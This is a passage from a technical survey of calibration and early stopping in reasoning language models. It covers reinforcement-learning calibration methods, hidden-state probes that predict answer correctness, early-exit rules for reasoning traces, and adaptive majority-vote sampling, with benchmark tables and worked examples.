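| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Fan and colleagues | RLVR | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.335 |
| | RLCR | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.170 |
| | DCPO | 71.5% | 0.222 | 0.205 |
| | CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.117 |

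All the repairs transferred to some extent, since each had a lower ECE than RLVR in the new domain in every comparison. ECE on general questions was still large, at 0.17 or more. Code and mathematics are closer to each other than mathematics is to factual questions, so CREDO's 0.117 is not evidence that it would transfer better than CalibSFT or RL-ARC.

RLCR's effect on accuracy in these experiments ranged from a gain of about one point to a loss of 3.5 points. The loss was much larger for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, for which Lee and Lee measured accuracies of 59.5% with RLVR, 52.1% with RLCR and 56.7% with RL-ARC. That model is the closest to a long-reasoning model in these comparisons. Ma and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with thinking off, and RLCR's outputs on HotpotQA averaged 249 tokens, so RLCR's effect on the accuracy of models that write long traces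 remains uncertain.

Evaluations disagree about DCPO's advantage over RLCR. Fan and colleagues confirmed that DCPO was more accurate, but found that its ECE on mathematics was worse than that of plain RLVR. Wang and colleagues found that DCPO was slightly less accurate than RLCR but had a better ECE on mathematics. Each of the newer methods performed best in the paper that introduced it, and none of these papers compares CREDO, CalibSFT and RL-ARC with one another.

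A separate estimator does not reduce accuracy because it leaves the RLVR model unchanged. Fan and colleagues added a small output layer to a GRPO model and trained it to predict correctness. On mathematics it reached an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.902, close to CREDO's 0.094 and 0.933. Such estimators have transferred less well to other kinds of questions. Lee and Lee's external estimator for Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.83 on mathematics but 0.57 on general questions, where RLCR reached 0.66 and RL-ARC 0.69. Damani and colleagues found a similar gap on unfamiliar questions, with an AUROC of 0.58 for a full-sized classifier and 0.68 for RLCR.

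## Do a model's hidden states show whether its reasoning will succeed?

A separate estimator can use a model's hidden states as well as its text and token probabilities. At every token, each layer produces a hidden state, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Qwen3-8B). The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's hidden state, so that state contains all the information in those probabilities and perhaps more. A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced them.

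### Building a probe from intermediate answers

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, then checks it or tries another method. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to judge whether these intermediate answers were correct. They split each trace into paragraphs and grouped the paragraphs into chunks, starting a new chunk at words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "double-check". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the correct one. The researchers merged any chunk without an answer into a neighbouring chunk that had one.

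Suppose the correct answer is 36. The model first gets 40, tries again and gets 36, then confirms 36 by another method. This trace has three chunks, labeled 0, 1 and 1. For each chunk, the probe's input is the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's last token. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 1,000 training problems from MATH gave 6,259 chunks, about six per problem.

The simplest probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

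where h is the hidden state, w has one learned weight for each of its numbers, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Fifteen of the 24 probes had this form, and the others had a small extra layer. Training gave wrong answers more weight because they were usually rarer, which by itself pushes the probabilities down. With the weights for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, the best score for an answer with a 90% chance of being right would be about 0.84. Good calibration was therefore not guaranteed.

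The experiment covered six reasoning models, QwQ-32B and five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model had a separate probe for GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.7, but their result for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on KnowLogic is 0.67. ECE was at most 0.10 for 21 of the 24 probes and at most 0.14 for the other three.

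The AIME results are the least certain. The test used the 30 problems from 2025, and the AUROC above 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B comes from 104 intermediate answers to 25 of them. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80, but its probabilities were no more accurate than a constant. The published precision and recall imply that about 12% of this model's AIME answers were correct. Always predicting 12% would have given a Brier score of about 0.10, compared with the probe's 0.11.

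Zhang and colleagues also found that a probe did much worse on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they suggest that training on long traces strengthens the signal. Later results make this doubtful. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.956 for probes on finished MATH-500 solutions from the ordinary Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 0.852 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

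### Predicting an answer and stopping at it

Hidden states carry some information about whether an answer will be correct before the model writes it. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of every paragraph to predict whether the next intermediate answer would be right. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79% near the answer. It was about 10 points lower halfway through the reasoning leading to that answer, and 14 points lower a tenth of the way through. About 70% of the test answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate as the probe at the halfway point. AUROC, which that strategy would not raise above chance, also rose towards the answer.

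The researchers then used the probe to decide when R1-Distill-Llama-8B should stop. They ended the trace at the first intermediate answer whose score passed a threshold, and returned that answer. On MATH, the full traces were right 88.6% of the time. A threshold of 0.9 gave the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens, and a threshold of 0.85 used 24% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy to 88.2%, a loss of about two problems. At a threshold of 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for a rule that stopped after a fixed number of chunks and used about as many tokens.

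The thresholds behind these savings were compared on the test problems themselves, and the probe was trained on the same kind of problem. This exit rule also needs labelled traces, unlike rules based on the model's token probabilities.

### Calibration on new kinds of questions

A threshold of 0.85 is useful only if a score of 0.85 reflects about the same probability of a correct answer from one test to another. The table lists the AUROC and then the ECE of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's probes on each test.

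| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

The probe trained on MATH had an ECE of 0.03 on MATH and 0.28 on AIME. Its AUROC on AIME was 0.76, only slightly below the 0.80 of a probe trained on earlier AIME problems. The switch to AIME therefore hurt the probe's calibration more than its ability to rank answers. This is probably because the model's intermediate answers were right about 70% of the time on MATH and 12% on AIME, so scores learned on MATH were too high. Rescaling the scores with labelled AIME answers could correct much of this, but a user facing an unfamiliar kind of question has no such labels.

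In the other five models, probes trained on MATH had an ECE between 0.07 and 0.18 on AIME. Probes could also fail to rank correct answers above incorrect ones on a new dataset. For QwQ-32B, the MATH probe had an AUROC of only 0.55 on GSM8K, which is easier than MATH.

### Is the probe detecting a hard question?

A probe can predict failure by recognizing that a question is hard, without any information about how this attempt is going. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits AUROC to show the difference:

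AUROC = λ · AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) · AUROC between questions

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs whose traces answer the same question. In the earlier example, the easy question has nine correct traces out of ten and the hard one has one, so 18 of the 100 right–wrong pairs come from the same question and λ = 0.18. A score based only on difficulty has an AUROC of 0.5 on those pairs and 0.99 on the rest, for 0.90 overall. With one trace per question, λ is zero, so the AUROC includes no comparisons between traces for the same question.

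To test how well problem difficulty alone predicts success, Bulut scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 traces by how often the other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This score uses nothing from the trace itself, yet its AUROC was 0.873, higher than many published results for probes.

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reported an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe applied after just four tokens of reasoning. Bulut rebuilt this experiment with public traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B attempting each of 128 MATH problems 256 times. Across problems, the AUROC after four tokens was 0.849. When attempts were compared only with others at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, it was 0.496, and it stayed close to chance at every point tested up to 512 tokens.

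A probe trained to compare attempts at the same problem did slightly better, with an average AUROC of 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three problems. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered with almost no reasoning.

Hidden states contain information about difficulty. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) recovered part of it with linear probes during generation, even after removing the effect of trace length. Hidden states also contain information about position. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) trained a linear probe to predict which tenth of a trace a token came from. For Qwen3-4B, the probe was right 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Position matters for mid-trace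 probes because a model often corrects itself, so a later intermediate answer may be more likely to be right.

Zhang and colleagues test their probes on a harder task than the four-token probe's, because one trace can contain both right and wrong answers. Bulut didn't rerun their experiment but predicts that controlling for difficulty would shrink the reported gains.

Yuan and colleagues compared finished traces for the same problem. In four ordinary models, wrong traces had higher error scores on average, but the gaps were small. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the gaps correspond to AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.69. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, right traces had higher scores on average, although only 14 problems had both right and wrong traces. Using the probe for Qwen2.5-3B to choose the best of 12 traces gave the right answer 62% of the time, compared with 75% for a majority vote.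 We would expect this result if the probe is much better at recognizing hard questions than bad traces.

### Three kinds of wrong trace

A probe that detects wrong traces may still detect some kinds better than others. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (October 2026) sorted wrong traces by whether the model could still have recovered. They used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on 35,854 hard mathematics problems, with about four traces per problem. They divided each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens and ran rollouts from roughly every second step.

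Suppose three traces all end in a wrong answer. In the first, which Subhnil and colleagues call a capability gap, no rollout reaches the right answer from the question alone or from any later step. In the second, four of eight rollouts succeed after the model sets up the right equation, but it then makes a sign error, and no rollout succeeds from that step onward. They call this single-step failure a PIT. In the third, which they call a near miss, two of eight rollouts still succeed from the final step.

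The formal definition uses the best continuation value at step t or any later step:

V*ₜ = max of Vₛ over all s ≥ t

The failing step is the first one where V*ₜ is 0.1 or less. Because V*ₜ is a maximum, a dip from which the trace later recovers doesn't count as the failing step. If V*ₜ is already that low at the bare question, the trace counts as a capability gap, and if it never falls that low, the trace counts as a near miss.

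The main probe uses the hidden states of all the steps so far to estimate the chance that the final answer will be correct. At the end of a trace, it had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model verified or backtracked and where the final answer appeared, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's lead was too large to be due to chance, but it was below the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as evidence that the hidden states contain useful information. After they removed the effects of trace length, difficulty, problem source and answer format, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72.

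The next table shows how often the probe missed each kind of failure, where a miss is a wrong trace scored 0.5 or higher.

| Failure type | Share of wrong traces, 4B / 8B | Missed by the probe, 4B / 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% / 53% | 72% / 80% |
| Single-step failure | 39% / 38% | 71% / 81% |
| Near miss | 5% / 9% | 49% / 47% |

The high miss rates are partly due to the cutoff. About 83% of Qwen3-8B's traces were correct, so a calibrated probe gives most traces a score well above 0.5. Raising the cutoff would catch more errors and produce more false alarms. But the cutoff doesn't explain why the probe missed single-step failures so much more often than near misses. The gap was still 12.5 percentage points for the larger model and 3.7 for the smaller after controlling for trace length, difficulty, answer position and the chance of recovery at the start. One plausible reason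 is that a model can continue as smoothly from a sign error as from a correct step.

This weakness comes from how the probe was trained, and not necessarily from the hidden states. A second probe used the same hidden states but was trained on rollout success rates for the incorrect traces, and it tended to score single-step failures lower than near misses. Its training targets favoured that order because near misses, unlike single-step failures, can by definition still succeed at the end.

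How a failure is classified depends partly on the rollout length limit. The original traces could run to about 16,000 tokens, but each rollout stopped at 4,096. If a problem takes 10,000 tokens to solve, rollouts from its early steps may be cut off before they reach an answer. If the trace goes wrong while the remaining work is still too long for a rollout, the failure counts as a capability gap, even if another full attempt would succeed. Bulut saw the same effect in Ministral-3's traces, where apparent breakthroughs mostly occurred when the rest of the solution became short enough to fit the rollout limit.

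### Finding the step that went wrong

Single-step failures usually happen late in a trace. The typical failing step came 70% of the way through for Qwen3-4B and 75% for Qwen3-8B, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that always picks the same relative position. If that position is 75%, the rule picks step 30 in a trace with steps numbered from 0 to 40.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the researchers trained a probe directly on the location of the failing step and tested it on 2,289 failures from new problems. The probe came within two steps of the failing step 46.3% of the time, while the length rule did so 46.9% of the time. The probe did worse than the rule in all ten training runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points with one way of weighting the training data, but did not reliably beat it with the other. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the only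 probe they tested scored 42.9%, against 50.3% for the rule.

This is weak evidence that the hidden states lack the information. Because of a processing error, the researchers took many hidden states up to 512 tokens too early, and in about half of the traces, the state used for the final step came from an earlier step. The labels are also noisy. Even if a fifth of all rollouts from a step would succeed, eight rollouts will all fail about 17% of the time. Some failing steps are probably marked in the wrong place, which limits the score any method could achieve.

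### Two answers to the same question

The clearest sign that early hidden states carry information beyond a problem's difficulty comes from a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times. A revised version from November 2026 added tests that control for difficulty.

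The model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown, given a few facts and rules. Kirin averaged the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of each response and excluded responses that had already stated an answer. On the first set of questions, a probe predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities.

A second set of 1,164 harder questions was used to test how much of the prediction question difficulty could explain. The baseline, which combined token probabilities with six facts about each question, such as the length of the required proof, had an AUROC of 0.681. The hidden states alone had 0.683, and adding them to the baseline gave 0.734. The uncertainty interval for this gain of 0.053 just includes zero. One of the six facts was which option was correct, so the baseline was stricter than any a user could build for a new question.

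Comparing a right and a wrong response to the same question removes differences in question difficulty. The probe gave the right response the higher score in 74% of 73 such pairs (interval 64% to 83%). Ouro-RLTT's responses had a limit of 448 tokens, so 48 tokens covered a much larger part of the reasoning than in a long trace, which may explain the apparent conflict with Bulut's results.

The probe may have been detecting how soon a response reached its final answer. The wrong response got there sooner in most pairs, and the probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs, compared with 52% of the rest. Much of this information was also in the visible text, since a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the 73 pairs. The result may not generalize well to other datasets or models. The probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% on a related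 Ouro model, and neither figure is clearly different from chance.

### Does the model use this information?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but fail to use this information. Their evidence is that the models kept reasoning after the probe was already confident. But the probe was trained on thousands of answers labelled right or wrong, and a pattern it can find with that training doesn't necessarily affect the rest of the network.

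Researchers test whether a model uses a pattern in its hidden states by changing those states and observing the effect on its output. A linear probe's weights define a direction, and moving the hidden state along it raises or lowers the probe's estimated chance of success. Yuan and colleagues removed the error direction while two ordinary Qwen2.5 models were generating solutions. At the strongest setting, accuracy rose by four points in one model and fell by six in the other. In another test, they blended in hidden states from correct traces, and the smaller model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero. This drop shows that the change disrupted the model, but not whether the model normally uses the probe's signal.

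Other attempts also failed to improve reasoning consistently. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, where they could compare many layers, positions and ways of choosing a direction. A probe predicted success with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of a trace, but none of the directions consistently improved the model's reasoning. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction in Ouro-RLTT and found no consistent gain either.

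Steering along a probe's direction can work for other properties. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used probes to predict the answer a model was about to give. Moving the hidden states towards the opposite answer changed the output more often than moving them in an unrelated direction, but few answers changed in the one reasoning model tested. Probe quality may also matter. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), removing two directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on how often models switched their answers, while removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced switching by 4.8 percentage points.

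Accuracy is a demanding test of whether a model uses an estimate of its own correctness, because making the model more certain of a wrong answer doesn't correct it. If the model uses such an estimate, changing the estimate should first affect whether the model checks its work, backtracks or stops. Nwadike and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering changed how much reasoning models backtracked, so testing for such effects is feasible. The failed attempts to raise accuracy therefore leave open whether a model's estimate of its own correctness influences how long it thinks.

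A probe can be useful to an outsider in either case. When Kirin accepted only the 70% of logic answers that a probe scored highest, 92.6% were right, compared with 88.4% when selecting by length and token probabilities alone. That probe used the whole response up to its final-answer line. The probe on the first 48 tokens added nothing measurable to a baseline that used the agreement, length and token probabilities of four full responses, but it gives an estimate after only 48 tokens of a single response.

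## When can a model stop thinking early?

A reasoning model often reaches its final answer well before the end of its trace. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) split R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces on MATH-500 into segments at points of high token entropy. Dropping the last segment removed 26.8% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%. Dropping the last four removed 67.4% and lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. An early-exit method has to find a good stopping point without seeing the rest of the trace.

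Most methods follow the same steps. Software pauses the model at a checkpoint, for example every 64 tokens or whenever the model writes "Wait". It inserts the marker that normally ends the thinking section, adds a cue such as "Final answer:", and has the model write a trial answer. The software then scores this answer. If the score reaches a threshold, the trace ends there. Otherwise, the software deletes everything after the checkpoint, and the model continues thinking from that point.

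*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-32B. Two people's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the problem is to find the second person's age in ten years. The correct answer is 109, and the full trace had 1,060 tokens.

| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

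The first trial answer, 99, is the person's present age. A rule that stopped after two matching answers would have returned 99 after 128 tokens. A rule that waited for three matching answers would have returned 109 after 1,024 tokens, but the seven trial answers would have used most of the tokens saved by stopping early, leaving a net saving of fewer than ten.

### Three exit rules

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, introduced DEER, which asks for a trial answer wherever the model starts a new line of thought with a word such as "Wait". Its score is the average probability of the trial answer's n tokens:

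C = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the most likely token at position i. In April 2025, they tested four R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500, AMC, GPQA Diamond and AIME. Average length fell by 30% to 43%, and average accuracy rose by 1.7 to 5.7 points.

DEER's accuracy gains may partly reflect a weak baseline. It raised the largest model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 48.5% to 59.1%, but Zeng and colleagues measured 63% for the same model with full traces. The smallest model scored 5.6% without early exit, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its traces must have ended without a usable answer. In the final version of the paper, Yang et al. (2026) tested 11 models on 10 benchmarks and reported that DEER shortened traces by an average of 19.1% to 80.1% and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 5.0 points.

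Dynasor-CoT decides when to stop by checking whether successive trial answers agree, instead of using token probabilities. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, describe it as one use of Certaindex, their general measure of how settled an answer is. The method asks for a trial answer at regular intervals, such as every 64 tokens, and stops when the share of the last w trial answers that match the newest one reaches a threshold. It ignores any trial answer that contains a word such as "wait" or "hmm". With the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen models on AIME, AMC and MATH-500, it used 11% to 29% fewer tokens at the same accuracy. The supporting proof shows that a stable trial answer tends to match the answer the full trace would give, but that answer may be wrong.

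*Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a probe on the model's hidden states, instead of trial answers, to decide when to stop. One version estimates whether stopping now would give the same answer as the full trace. It averages the estimates over ten reasoning steps and stops when the average reaches a threshold chosen by a statistical test on held-out questions. The paper tests the method on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and QwQ-32B. On 50 test questions from the same collection as the training data, it saved up to 60% of thinking tokens with little loss of accuracy. On AIME, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, the Qwen model's probe saved at most 20%, and on MATH-500 it did no better than cutting every trace at a fixed length.

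### Choosing a threshold on held-out questions

If the confidence threshold is too low, the model can stop reasoning before it corrects a mistake. Suppose it misreads a condition and gives a trial answer of 40 with a confidence of 0.92, but would find the mistake 2,000 tokens later and answer 36. With a threshold of 0.90, the model would stop early and return the wrong answer, 40.

To choose a threshold, one can let the model finish its traces on questions with known answers, record a trial answer at every checkpoint, and work out what would have happened under each threshold. This table uses invented numbers for 200 held-out questions. The model solves 160 of them with full reasoning, which uses an average of 5,000 tokens.

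| Threshold | Average tokens, with checks | Tokens saved | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4,250 | 15% | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 3,500 | 30% | 4 | 2 | 79% |
| 0.90 | 2,750 | 45% | 7 | 3 | 78% |

An early exit loses a correct answer when it returns a wrong one but full reasoning would have reached the correct one, and it avoids a wrong answer when it returns a correct one that the model would later have abandoned.

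Suppose the operator accepts losing at most 5% of all questions. All three thresholds meet this limit on the sample, but 0.90 may have met it by luck. A threshold with a true loss rate of 5% would lose seven or fewer of 200 questions about 21% of the time, but four or fewer only 2.6% of the time. Learn-then-Test, the procedure that thought calibration uses, accepts a threshold only if the probability of getting so few losses by luck is below a chosen level, such as 5%. It tests the most cautious threshold first and stops at the first failure, so trying many thresholds doesn't raise the chance of accepting a bad one. Here it accepts 0.99 and 0.95 but not 0.90, so the operator would choose 0.95 and save 30% of the tokens. With these settings, even a threshold that loses no answers needs at least 59 held-out questions to pass.

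Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, tested a correction for sample size with Qwen3-8B on AIME problems. They chose thresholds on 50 problems and measured the error rate on the rest, repeating this for 40 random splits. When they chose thresholds that only met the target error rate on the 50 problems, the error rate on the rest often exceeded the target. With the correction, it consistently stayed below the target.

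### Independent comparisons

Early-exit papers usually measure savings against full reasoning. Dong and colleagues added a simpler baseline, a fixed token budget, where they cut every long trace at the same length and asked the model for one answer. They also trained LearnStop, a small classifier that uses the trial answer's confidence and stability, the number of tokens used, and the frequency of words such as "wait". They allowed each method to lose at most 5% of questions. They rebuilt the published signals with a common set of checkpoints, so the results compare the signals, not the original systems. The table shows the percentage of tokens saved with Qwen3-8B.

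| Benchmark | Fixed budget | Successive agreement | Choice of four signals | LearnStop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.1 | 20.7 | 19.8 | 45.7 |
| MATH-500 | 13.7 | 9.6 | 8.1 | 25.2 |
| AQuA (mathematics with options) | 18.7 | 11.9 | 9.0 | 29.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 | 17.3 | 16.6 | 26.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 11.0 |

The four signals include DEER's trial-answer confidence and Dynasor-CoT's agreement. Stopping on agreement saved less than the fixed budget in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and choosing among the four signals saved less in 13. If a signal is sometimes high for a wrong answer, meeting the 5% limit requires a very strict threshold, so few traces stop early. Testing four signals together also requires a stricter test, which reduces the savings further.

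LearnStop saved an average of 22.7% across the 15 combinations, only slightly more than the fixed budget's 20.5%. It did clearly better with the Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500, where its accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points below that of full reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, the fixed budget saved more with all four models.

*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (Hosseini, Tigalappanavara et al., September 2026) tested DEER on four newer models and averaged the results over five mathematics, science and coding benchmarks.

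| Model | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, DEER | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.1% | 48.7% | 49.8% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 60.8% | 53.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.4% | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.4% | 69.9% | 2.5% |

Some of the largest losses were on code. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, fell from 93.3% to 50.8%. By contrast, the first DEER paper reported that outputs on programming tasks became 64.9% shorter and slightly more accurate. The poor results may be due to the predictable syntax that makes up much of a program, which can keep the average token probability high even when the algorithm is wrong. DEER barely affected gpt-oss-20b, perhaps because it rarely writes the words that trigger a trial answer. DEER was a baseline for Hosseini and colleagues' own method, so a threshold tuned for each model might have done better.

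### What should the score predict?

An exit rule needs to predict whether more thinking would improve the trial answer, not whether that answer is right. Dong and colleagues therefore trained LearnStop to treat stopping as safe if the trial answer is correct or if full reasoning would fail anyway. With the Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500, this increased token savings by 3.6 to 9.7 points compared with training the same classifier to predict correctness, although predicting correctness worked better in three other combinations of model and dataset.

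Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that their probe for predicting whether the answer would stay the same generally kept within its error limits on new benchmarks, while their probe for predicting correctness was overconfident.

*TERMINATOR*, a successor by Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (March 2026), predicts whether the model's eventual answer has already appeared in the trace. To make training labels, another language model marks where the final answer first appears in each finished trace. A classifier trained on these labels makes a prediction from the hidden states at every token, and the trace ends when most of the last ten predictions are positive. On MATH-500, AIME 2025, HumanEval and GPQA, this shortened traces by an average of 14% to 55%. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, no competing method had both higher accuracy and shorter traces.

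Hosseini and colleagues' method, ConfSFT, uses no exit rule. They fine-tuned models to predict the confidence of their trial answers at points along their own traces, with no reward for shorter traces. The models then used 10% to 19% fewer tokens, a smaller saving than DEER's on three of the four models. Average accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +1.1 points.

### Confident mistakes and unsuitable thresholds

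As with a final answer, the preceding trace can inflate a trial answer's probability even when the answer is wrong. DEER's average can also hide a low-probability token. Four tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 and 0.99 average 0.89, although the probability of the whole answer is only 0.58.

DEER's checkpoints may come at a bad moment. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that early uses of "Wait" more often lead to attempts to revise the reasoning, while later ones recheck a decision the model has already made. Because DEER prompts the model for a trial answer in place of "Wait", an early exit can prevent a revision that would have fixed a mistake.

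A stopping rule that is safe on one set of questions can be unsafe on another. Dong and colleagues chose fixed budgets and LearnStop thresholds on one benchmark and applied them to another with the same model. Each type of rule exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 pairs of benchmarks, mostly when the new benchmark had longer traces. For example, the rules chosen for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K lost 22.6% of questions on MATH-500 with the fixed budget and 21.6% with LearnStop. Choosing the threshold again on labelled questions from the new benchmark brought the average loss below 5% in every pair. An operator can't detect such losses from the returned answers alone, because they don't show what the model would have answered if it had continued. To measure the losses, the operator has to let the model finish its traces on a labelled sample.

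### The cost of checking

Checking every 64 tokens adds about 8% to the length of the reasoning if each trial answer takes five tokens. LearnStop's 14 checkpoints are further apart, and its checks added 0.8% to 7.2%. These figures assume that the software keeps the model's earlier computations in memory.

Checking costs much more if a service charges for resending the trace. After 4,000 reasoning tokens, a check requires sending those tokens once to get the trial answer and again to resume. If input tokens cost a quarter as much as output tokens, the check costs as much as 2,000 tokens of new reasoning. At that price, LearnStop's savings for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K fell from 50.6% to zero, while the fixed budget, which checks only once, still saved 23.6%.

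Closing the thinking section also doesn't always stop the model from reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that some models kept reasoning in the answer section and then closed the thinking section a second time. With DEER, averaged across five benchmarks, QwQ-32B did this on 33.9% of questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 16.3% and Qwen3-14B on 1.3%. When R1-Distill-Qwen-14B did this on AIME, the extra reasoning had a median length of 4,674 tokens. Counting only the tokens in the original thinking section would therefore overstate the savings.

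### Ready answers and hopeless attempts

A model might stop because its answer is ready or because the attempt is unlikely to succeed, and these cases depend on different quantities. When a trial answer is wrong, the model should keep thinking if the continuation value is 0.7, but more thinking would probably be wasted if it is 0.02.

Wang, Suresh and colleagues use a separate threshold for each case. The upper threshold ends the trace when confidence is high enough to return the answer. The lower threshold ends it when confidence is not rising fast enough. After ω tokens of a total budget B, the minimum confidence needed to continue is

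λ(ω) = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c(ω − sB)))

where l and u are the lowest and highest values of the threshold, c controls how steeply it rises, and s sets the point where it is halfway between them. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, l = 0, u = 0.9, s = 0.5 and c = 0.0005, an attempt needs a confidence of 0.11 after 4,000 tokens, 0.45 after 8,000 and 0.79 after 12,000.

The researchers tested this on mixtures of AIME and GPQA questions that Qwen3-8B could or could not solve within its full budget. When three-quarters were solvable, the upper threshold alone provided most of the token savings. When half or more were unsolvable, confidence in many traces never reached the upper threshold, so they ran to the limit. Adding the lower threshold then saved tokens at similar accuracy. DeepConf similarly cuts off weak traces when a model samples many at once.

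Fixed budgets also save tokens on hopeless attempts, since stopping a trace that would have failed anyway can't lose a correct answer. This helps explain their success on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-8B got about 24% of questions wrong even with full reasoning. But neither a fixed budget nor agreement between trial answers distinguishes a ready answer from a hopeless attempt. With separate thresholds for the two cases, a system can return the ready answers and send the hopeless questions to a person or a stronger model.

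Giving up is also risky, because a slow attempt may still succeed. Wang, Suresh and colleagues chose thresholds on questions with short traces and applied them to questions with long ones. The lower threshold stayed within its error limit less reliably than the upper one.

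## When can sampling of further traces stop?

Besides ending individual traces early, a system that takes a majority vote can save tokens by sampling traces one at a time and stopping once the leading answer is unlikely to lose its lead. Sampling a fixed number wastes traces on easy questions, where the first few often settle the vote.

### When the lead is safe

*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan et al., 2023) introduced this approach as Adaptive-Consistency. After each trace, the rule counts the votes v₁ and v₂ for the two most common answers and ignores all other answers. Let p be the probability that a new trace gives the leading answer, given that it gives one of these two. With a uniform prior on p, the posterior is Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1), and sampling stops when the posterior probability that p exceeds ½ passes 95%.

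If all v traces agree, the density of p is proportional to pᵛ, so

P(p > ½) = 1 − (½)ᵛ⁺¹

This is 93.75% after three identical answers and 96.9% after four, so the rule stops at four. Each vote for another answer delays it.

| Votes for the runner-up | Votes the leader needs | Traces in all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 |

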